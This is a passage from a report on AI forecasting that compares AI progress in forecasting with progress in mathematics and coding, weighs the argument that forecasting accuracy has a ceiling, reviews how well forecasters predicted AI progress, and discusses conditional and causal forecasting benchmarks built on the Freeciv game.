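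| Did what no human had done | September 2025: solved a contest problem that no human team solved. Source: Google DeepMind | May 2026: an 80-year-old Erdős problem. Source: Castelvecchi. November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis. Source: International Business Times | Not shown by December 2026: Metaculus Pros still level with the best bots. Source: Wilson |

In the last row, beating every team at a five-hour contest is a much smaller feat than settling a question that had been open for 167 years. The human teams might have solved the remaining problem with another hour. The Riemann proof was also a collaboration between a mathematician and Claude, so it doesn't show what Claude can do alone. International Business Times mentions a rival proof, written entirely by people and released on the same day, but describes it only as a claim.

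### How long was the lag?

Measured against elite contestants, forecasting trailed mathematics and coding by an estimated 9 to 12 months. The ForecastBench announcement in July 2026 came 12 months after the olympiad in July 2025 and 10 months after the ICPC in September 2025. The bots in Metaculus' spring tournament were already nearly level with the Pros on questions that closed by April 2026, nine months after the olympiad. Other reasonable pairings of milestones give quite different estimates.

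| Coding or mathematics milestone | Forecasting milestone | Forecasting's lag |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC, September 2025 | Near-parity in Metaculus' spring tournament, April 2026 | 7 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | First AI win in the Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Top 0.2% on a programming contest site, December 2024 | Parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | 19 months |
| GPT-4's SAT result, March 2023 | Overtaking the public, July 2024 to October 2025 | 16 to 31 months |
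| All ten First Proof problems, not reached by June 2026 | Parity on ForecastBench, July 2026 | None, and possibly a lead |

The December 2024 entry refers to OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI estimated that o3's rating on the contest site Codeforces put it above 99.8% of competitors. The lag almost doubles if that is the standard for elite coding, but it may disappear if the standard is research mathematics, because the best publicly available system in the First Proof test still failed four out of ten problems a month before forecasters announced parity.

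Professional coding could also reverse the order. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On that evidence, AI matched expert forecasters before it matched ordinary professionals at Epoch. The comparison is loose because a forecaster in a tournament answers a well-defined question, while an employee often has to work out what the question is.

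The human opponents also differ. Olympiad contestants are teenagers, about one in ten of whom win gold, while Metaculus' Pros are adults with long records who work as a team of ten. If the standard were a place in the top tenth of a strong field, AI might have met it in forecasting before mathematics. A simple Metaculus bot finished in the top 5% of an open contest in early 2025, several months before the olympiad result. That rank overstated the bot's ability, and an open contest is weaker than a field of national olympiad teams, but the example shows that the lag depends heavily on the standard.

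Access to models may also explain part of the lag. For the olympiad and the ICPC, OpenAI used experimental models that were unavailable to outside developers. Most leading forecasting systems came from start-ups that build on commercial models, so these companies had to wait until comparable models were released. Forecasting results also arrive late because the questions have to resolve first. Both effects make forecasting look further behind than it would if one company had tested the same model in all three fields on the same day.

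A lag of 9 to 12 months is therefore a fair summary of the contest results, but it is not constant enough to safely predict when the next milestone will come. The order of the milestones is more reliable than the length of the lag. In contests, AI reached both the ordinary and the elite level in coding and mathematics before it did in forecasting. Exceptions appear only in comparisons of forecasting tournaments with research or professional work.

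Since then the gap between the fields has grown in a way the lag doesn't measure. Sixteen months passed between the olympiad gold and the Riemann proof. Five months after the parity announcement, no one has shown that AI forecasts better than the best human teams. If forecasting followed the same timeline as mathematics, it would produce a result comparable to the Erdős result around May 2027 and one comparable to the Riemann proof around November 2027. But it is hard to say what a comparable forecasting result would be, because a forecaster who already knows an event's true chance can't improve on that forecast, while mathematicians have a large supply of harder problems, and solving any of them is an obvious advance.

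### The argument for a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that human limitations leave room for AI to far surpass people, as it did in chess, on only a few real-world cognitive tasks. On many others, including forecasting, they think people are already close to the limit, because events are partly random and most of the remaining error is unavoidable. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools.

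In terms of the Brier score, the argument is that trained people's own error is already small compared with the floor. The most that any AI could gain over them is that error. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and the human team puts it too low. A perfect forecaster would have these leads over the team:

| Human team's forecast | Perfect forecaster's Brier lead | Lead on Metaculus' head-to-head scale | Independent questions needed to detect the Brier lead |
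|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.7 | about 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 2.6 | about 260 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 9.2 | 64 |

The last column gives the number of questions needed for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Metaculus asks roughly 100 shared questions a season. At that rate, even a perfect AI would need years to show a clear lead over trained people who are usually within five points of the truth, but only one season if they are usually 20 points off.

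So far the prediction has held. The bots drew level with the Pros in the spring of 2026 and were still level in the summer, and the July result on ForecastBench was a tie. But a skill rising steadily past the human level would also be level with it for a while, so two level seasons are what one would expect early on in either case.

The claim that people are near the limit is more doubtful than the prediction itself. When Bridgewater's researchers averaged their AI's forecasts with market prices, the result was slightly more accurate than the prices alone. Unless leaked information caused the improvement, prices in heavily traded markets contained avoidable errors. But this is evidence about markets, and Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about trained people.

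Many AI systems also seem to outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, some of which concern counts of riots and other political violence. A small program that calculated base rates might let a human team catch up on those questions. Since Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly allow simple tools, the dataset results don't refute their claim.

The limit depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that reads local news in dozens of languages can reduce its lowest achievable error without getting better at weighing evidence. Human teams could use the same software to collect the news, but it would then be unclear which tools count as simple. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian version of an article from The Economist, says the key question is whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass.

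### Ceiling or delay

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in July 2026. He generally disagrees with them, but said he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposed treating it as a test. If AI forecasters reach the top human level and stay there, that level may be special in some way, and Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right that AI won't soon become superhuman at persuasion or research. If the forecasters keep improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He thought a year would give a good idea of the answer and two years would settle it.

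The first half of his inference is too generous to Kapoor and Narayanan. A plateau in forecasting could mean that forecasting has a high error floor, which would reveal little about fields without one. AI progress in mathematics has now gone well past the point where it might have stopped at the human level. De Neufville, who used to doubt that language models were suited to forecasting, says their success with open mathematical problems helped change his mind. His reasoning supports a delay in forecasting rather than a ceiling, but it concerns whether models can think of new ideas, not how much of politics anyone can predict.

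Alexander's trend also has to flatten at some point. He estimated that the best systems scored about 31 on Metaculus' scale in July, against 36 for the Pros, and that models were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would reach about 42 by July 2027, six points ahead. If these points are comparable to head-to-head points, a six-point lead is possible only if the Pros are often well over ten percentage points from the best available forecast. Another year at the same rate would add almost 11 points, which would require the Pros to be wrong by margins that are hard to believe given their records. So the trend could flatten in 2027 or 2028 even if AI became as accurate as the evidence allows and people had been nowhere near that limit.

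We can't tell from the latest result which of the two accounts is right. Between the spring and summer contests, the bots' score against the Pros rose by one point, with a standard error of about 3.6. Four months of improvement at Alexander's rate would have added 3.6 points if the Pros' performance hadn't changed. The data are consistent with both that rate and no improvement.

A delay will be much easier to confirm than a ceiling. If the bots were six points ahead of the Pros by mid-2027, a season or two of paired questions would probably show it. If the two tied, the bots could still have a small lead, and researchers would need several hundred more questions to rule it out. They could learn more from each question by choosing events a year or more away. The error floor is higher for distant events, but people's errors are probably larger too, so a better forecaster would have more room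 to improve on them.

Another test is to average the human team's forecasts with an AI's. If the team is already at the limit, the average should not score better than the team alone. A consistent improvement would show that the team had been making avoidable errors, even if the AI alone was no better than the team. As in a fair comparison with the market, both forecasts would have to be live and made at the same time.

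Comparing models could also help distinguish a ceiling on forecasting accuracy from a limit of training. GPT-6 Astra's successors will presumably keep improving at coding and mathematics. If they do, and several independently built forecasting systems that use different sources stop improving at about the same score, unavoidable error becomes the likelier explanation. If only the start-ups' current designs stall, and a model trained specifically to forecast then moves ahead, training was the obstacle.

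Whoever runs these tests would have to report geopolitical questions separately, because Kapoor and Narayanan made no prediction about share prices or swimming records. Alexander guessed in July that bots were very slightly better than the top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. Preseen's bot had just beaten every human entrant in Metaculus' finance tournament. An overall lead for AI could come entirely from questions like those, without contradicting Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about elections.

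## Forecasts about AI progress itself

Forecasters with proven records have repeatedly expected too little progress in AI. This limits how useful their forecasts are for guiding AI development, because a government that expects a dangerous capability in 2030 won't have safeguards ready if it arrives in 2027. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) concerns one such capability, the automation of AI research. Developers monitor it because it could speed up all later progress, but researchers disagree about what the current test results imply. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they disagreed most.

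Good forecasts of AI would also find users quickly. Astral Codex Ten points out that many people who work on AI safety take forecasts seriously, which politicians rarely do, and could use them to choose policies and grants.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

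Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities the groups assigned to four outcomes that happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
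| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, a forecast of 8.6% for the olympiad result would beat one of 2.3% by about 132 points.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not a significant difference. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but by less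 than specialists did. In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than specialists, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. Their errors on AI may therefore come from general caution rather than a misunderstanding of AI, although a handful of questions can't establish this.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One was to predict no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. The median forecast across all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

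The researchers also hoped to learn whose views of long-run risk to trust. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The correlations between accuracy on the early questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gave little reason to favor one view of long-run risk over another.

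This was a weak test. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which makes correlations harder to detect. The score also combined subjects where opposite tendencies helped. A participant who expected every technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions but worse on the climate questions. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

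Forecasters have since had the chance to learn from these misses. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 330 AI scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply.

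In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

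The score of 33% is only five problems out of 15. According to a note under the results, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, or three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all four combined. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The miss is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but the forecast may not have been as far off as it looks from the two percentages.

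Progress ran ahead of the panel's next forecast of this kind even sooner. In spring 2026 the panel predicted what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

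The experts and superforecasters could still have been right if progress had almost stopped in May. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months requires one doubling about every seven months, close to the average for 2019 to 2025, which *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts at a little less than two doublings a year. But horizons at the 50% success rate have doubled about every 4.5 months since GPT-4. The panel's medians seem to extend the older, slower trend.

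The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. It may have happened already. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is about five for GPT-6 Astra, whose reported 50% horizon is a working week, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies between models and METR has changed its tasks.

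The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, unlike in 2022. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. This suggests they were learning from the earlier results, though not yet enough.

Even people who expect rapid progress have been surprised. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one of its forecasters' median dates for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

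A METR employee who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions about 2026 in January and graded them in August. AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but the error differed greatly between tasks. In mathematics, AI was far ahead of her forecasts, and several systems got full marks at the 2026 olympiad. Progress in logistics and video roughly matched her forecasts. She had given AI a 20% chance of organising a 100-guest wedding by the end of the year and saw no sign of this happening, which she attributed to failings in reliability and judgment. She used AI models to help with the grading, and says her milestones favoured tasks that are easy to specify, where AI tends to do best.

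### The 5% forecast

The most striking miss concerns the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that "top human and AI superforecasters" had given AI a 5% chance that summer of solving one in 2026. The blog doesn't name the forecasters, date the forecast or state what would have counted as a solution.

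On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result shows that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If the question was whether AI would produce a correct solution, the forecasters gave a 5% probability to an event that apparently happened twice that year.

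If the question required the Clay Institute's approval, the answer is almost certainly No and 5% was too high, because the two-year waiting period rules out a proof first announced in 2026. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirms that the institute had made no award for either problem by 3 December.

None of the following public questions matches the reported forecast, and the differences in wording matter. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a prediction market that in June 2026 gave a 3% chance of an award before 2027. Traders could expect a solution any day and still be right that an award by then is unlikely. The market's rules normally exclude a counterexample or disproof, so traders might disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes result counts even if the Clay Institute accepted it.

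Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median date given by its 17 forecasters was December 2035. isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* whether AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. In November 2025 they gave AI a 38% chance.

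In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The respondents included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Assistance counts if five mathematicians would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Institute must also accept the solution.

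One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 because the waiting period would require a published solution by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians were both about 20%. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested that Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes.

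Hassabis was close, although a rival company got there first. Forecasters usually have good reason to discount claims from someone with a product to promote, and Mayland called this part of the work a "bullshit filter". Here, though, the claim was more informative than the history of the problems. That history also didn't reflect what mathematicians expected. Martin Hairer, a mathematician quoted by NPR, says everyone in the field expected Navier–Stokes to be the next problem solved.

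OpenAI's solution also depended on its decision to spend heavily. Daily Baltic reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Outsiders could hardly have predicted the spending, even if they had known exactly what the models could do.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasts of AI progress aren't always too low. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

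| Measure | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
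| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Their SWE-bench forecast may have been wrong partly because the benchmark contained faulty problems, which OpenAI discovered later.

These people were not a typical sample. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But general optimism doesn't explain their good results, because respondents who expected such AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

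Individual enthusiasts have also been badly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded AI experts' predictions about 32 milestones from an older survey, and judged that overall the experts had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress.

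### One miss or many

Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes badly wrong, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a long list of failed forecasts may reflect a single surprise.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance of happening this year. If the milestones are independent, the chance that all ten happen is one in ten billion, so seeing them all would be overwhelming evidence of bad forecasting. Now suppose that all ten will happen if a new training method works, that none will if it doesn't, and that the method has a 10% chance of working. Each milestone still has a 10% chance, but the chance that all ten happen is now also 10%. If they did, the forecaster would appear to have made ten bad forecasts, even though every probability was correct.

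The four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament are probably closer to the second case, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and contributed to the olympiad result.

Correlation is a less convincing explanation when forecasts miss in survey after survey. Panel members in late 2025 could see how far AI had come since 2022 and started from that new level. Forecasters who have fully adjusted to one surprise should be about as likely to guess too high as too low the next time. The coding and time-horizon forecasts were both too low again, but two misses in the same direction would often happen by chance, and the institute chose to highlight these two from a much longer list of questions. The uneven results on the METR employee's predictions also suggest that AI doesn't advance equally on every task, contrary to what the simplest version of the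 correlation argument assumes.

A second explanation is that base rates work badly when something is growing exponentially. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust a little for the present case. Mayland estimated that the Millennium problems had been open for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. At that rate of one solution per 700 problem-years, the chance that any of the remaining six is solved in a given year is less than 1%. A forecast of 5% is more than five times this base rate, so someone could follow the usual method carefully, adjust generously for AI, and still arrive at the number that now looks foolish.

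The AI Digest survey gives this explanation some support. Respondents predicted scores well on several benchmarks that had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI attributes the miss on Cybench partly to people who reasoned that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. But extrapolation failed on revenue, where many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year and the actual figure was about 4.8 times. An exponential trend can speed up, as METR's did, and a forecast that extends the long-run average growth rate will then be too low.

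The remaining possibility is that AI forecasters, like people, reason poorly about AI. This is plausible because language models learn from human writing, and most of the writing about AI in their training data describes older systems. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help. The model raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

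There is still little evidence that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says they have, just as people have, but its only figure is the 5% forecast, whose terms are unknown. There appears to be no published comparison that scores AI forecasters separately on questions about AI. Such a test would have to put the same live questions to people and AI systems, compare both with a simple extrapolation, and run for several years, because a hundred questions about one year's models might amount to only a few independent observations.

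## How far forecasting skill carries over to other judgment

Forecasters who did well on other subjects have repeatedly been wrong about AI, so accuracy on one subject doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Judgment also includes more than forecasting. A government choosing a policy has to work out what the policy would cause and which outcome it prefers. People who forecast well also tend to do well at some other kinds of reasoning. There is less evidence about AI systems, and it is more mixed.

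### What else superforecasters are good at

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave reasoning tasks to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. They ran two surveys six months apart, each with about 340 participants.

In one task, participants played a physician whose patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. The first test is positive for 90% of patients with the more likely disease and 20% of those with the other. The second is positive for 90% of patients with the less likely disease and 10% of those with the other. A physician who follows the results will choose the right treatment 90% of the time with the second test and 88% with the first. The first test is tempting because it will probably confirm what the physician already believes.

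Other problems asked participants to update a probability. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer.

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
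|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the mammogram problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a similar problem about HIV tests | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Chose an informative pair of clues in a spy game | 41% | 36% | 32% |

The superforecasters' advantage was smallest in the spy game, where participants had to work out which of two teams had sent a coded message. They could steal two of four data logs, and the useful choice was to get the same statistic for both teams, such as how often each used a certain cipher. Random choice would produce such a pair a third of the time. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters were not clearly better than regular forecasters at declining the useless test. On the probability problems, more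 superforecasters knew or applied the right rule, but those who got the answer wrong were usually no closer to it than other people who got it wrong.

When Mellers and colleagues combined the tasks into one score, its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for the unreliability of such short tests raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84. These correlations are strong, but the study design probably exaggerates them because it compared the top 2% of forecasters with much weaker groups and left out most of the people in between. Across individuals, the separate skills had an average correlation of only 0.20.

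The tasks were also puzzles whose answers follow from the rules of probability. The study supports the idea that good forecasters reason well in general, but it doesn't show that they make better choices when the options are unclear or people disagree about what matters.

### Why models may differ from people

Human skills can share a cause. Superforecasters, for example, were more intelligent, open-minded and motivated than the average forecaster, and these traits would also help with other reasoning tasks. A language model gets its skills from text and from the tasks its developers train it on, so its skills need not develop together. The mammogram problem has been in print since 1982, so a model could learn the solution from its training data and still be poor at weighing evidence on a new question. A test that separates superforecasters from students might therefore fail to separate good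 AI forecasters from bad ones.

Conversely, averaging and recalibration can raise a forecasting score without helping the model think of a better policy.

### Four questions about one law

Suppose a policymaker wants to avoid an AI-caused event that does more than $1 billion of damage, and is deciding whether to back a US law that pauses the training of the most advanced AI models. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that when an employee asked Claude Opus 5 about this case, the model gave such an event a 62% chance if the law passed before the end of 2026 and an 8% chance if it didn't.

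In explaining those two numbers, the model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would pass it that quickly only after a shock, which would also make heavy damage likely. Someone who saw only the numbers might conclude instead that the pause itself would make a disaster almost eight times as likely. The employee thought the model's answer was good but addressed the wrong question.

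The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce all three of Claude's probabilities in a case where the law reduces the risk. In this example, 200 of 10,000 possible futures include a crisis that turns politicians against AI.

| Type of future | Number of futures | Futures with heavy damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, law passes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Crisis, no law | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| No crisis, law passes | 50 | 3 | 6% |
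| No crisis, no law | 9,750 | 683 | 7% |

The law lowers the risk of heavy damage whether or not there is a crisis. But two-thirds of the futures with the law have a crisis, compared with 1% of those without it. Heavy damage therefore occurs in 93 of the 150 futures with the law (62%) and in 778 of the 9,850 without it (8%).

To find what the law causes, we have to compare the same mix of futures with and without it:

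P(damage | do(law)) = P(damage | law, crisis) × P(crisis) + P(damage | law, no crisis) × P(no crisis)

The "do" means that someone imposes the law, whatever the circumstances. With the law, the risk is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98, or about 7.7%. Without it, the same calculation gives 8.8%. So the law reduces the risk by 1.1 percentage points, even though the conditional forecast is 54 points higher with the law than without it. The formula is valid only if the crisis comes before the law and nothing else affects both the chance that the law passes and the risk of damage.

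| Question | Answer in the example | Can events score it? |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | 8.7% chance of heavy damage | Yes |
| What will happen if the law passes? | 62% chance | Only if it passes |
| What would the law cause? | A reduction of 1.1 points | Not directly, because only one option gets tried |
| What should we want? | Depends on how much we value what a pause would delay | No |

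ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests mostly test the first question. A forecaster can answer it well and still mislead the policymaker on the other three.

### Testing conditional forecasts

Astral Codex Ten reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test from about late 2025, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Their skill at ordinary forecasts therefore did not fully carry over even to a closely related kind of forecast. This account is second-hand and gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

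The institute's staff expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually, not to match ordinary forecasting all at once. They wouldn't guess whether current AI was better or worse at it than an average smart person. In November 2026 they expected a new test to give a better measure within a few months. Claude's answer about the pause suggests that at least one 2026 model understands what a conditional question means, although one good explanation can't show how accurate its forecasts are.

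Staff also told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones, as the formula above does with a single background condition. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies have measured how well it works. Adding conditions can also introduce errors. A forecaster that holds constant something the law would change, such as how fast companies improve their models, will miss part of the law's effect.

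FutureSearch's simpler method is to tell its AI to imagine advising a decision-maker who is about to act, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The company says this works if one person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant usually meets these conditions, but a law that needs the votes of Congress does not. The law is the company's own example, and it admits that it hasn't solved it. The company, which sells the service, says its forecasts seem to work as well as a great human adviser's, but it bases this on the AI's written reasoning and reports no test against outcomes.

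### Replaying events in a game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) builds a forecasting test from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game similar to *Civilization*. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts outcomes such as how many cities a civilization will have 30 to 210 turns later. Researchers can also save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions to see what the change caused.

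In two pilot studies, the researchers changed a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. On average, each of the nine models moved its forecasts closer to the new outcome after learning of the change. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 on the ordinary questions to 0.360 on those about the new republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Adding an irrelevant condition barely changed the score, so the "if" wording alone doesn't explain the poor result. The two findings are compatible if the new government made the game harder to predict and the model adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

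Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, not a full test of causal forecasting. The pilots also have no useful human benchmark yet. Ten people tried some of the ordinary forecasting questions, and their combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger study with eleven language models and 475 game worlds. The models forecast the course of the game, inferred hidden facts such as which rivals were most aggressive, and predicted the effects of changes that the researchers made to saved games. The score for predicted effects is

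1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 100 to some quantity and a model predicts 250, the error is 150 and the score is −0.5. In the standard version of the test, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and the lowest score was −0.65. Most models did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they overestimated many of the effects. They also changed their forecasts about as much after irrelevant edits as after real ones.

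Li and colleagues conclude that skill at forecasting quantities does not reliably extend to the other two skills, comparing the rivals' hidden traits and estimating effects. GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting quantities, did slightly worse than chance at comparing hidden traits. Across the eleven models, the published scores for these two tasks correlate at only about 0.07. The correlation between forecasting quantities and estimating effects is about 0.7, so better forecasters tended to be less bad at estimating effects. Some of that correlation arises because the models express the effects as forecasts of the same quantities. Both correlations are uncertain with so few models, but they suggest that how far forecasting skill carries over depends on the other skill.

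Lack of knowledge explains much of the models' difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual on how Freeciv works, its score for estimating effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13. A model that can use a manual this well has some ability to reason about causes, but nobody has an equally reliable manual for an economy or a war.

The study also tested whether the models gave useful advice to another AI playing the game. After 20 turns, plans revised with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 gained 1.40 and 1.28 more points than plans the player had reviewed by itself. Advice from Kimi K3 reduced the score by 0.66, although Kimi was the best forecaster of the four advisers. In one game, Claude corrected the player's assumption that a possible loss was certain and told it to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

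Sol and Claude were also the best of the four at inferring hidden facts, which may explain why their advice was better. Four advisers are too few to establish this, and Freeciv's built-in rivals follow programmed rules. But *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* reports a similar finding about real politics. Expert human forecasters found that AI systems' main strategic errors were in assessing leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would carry out their plans.

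### Predicting the results of experiments

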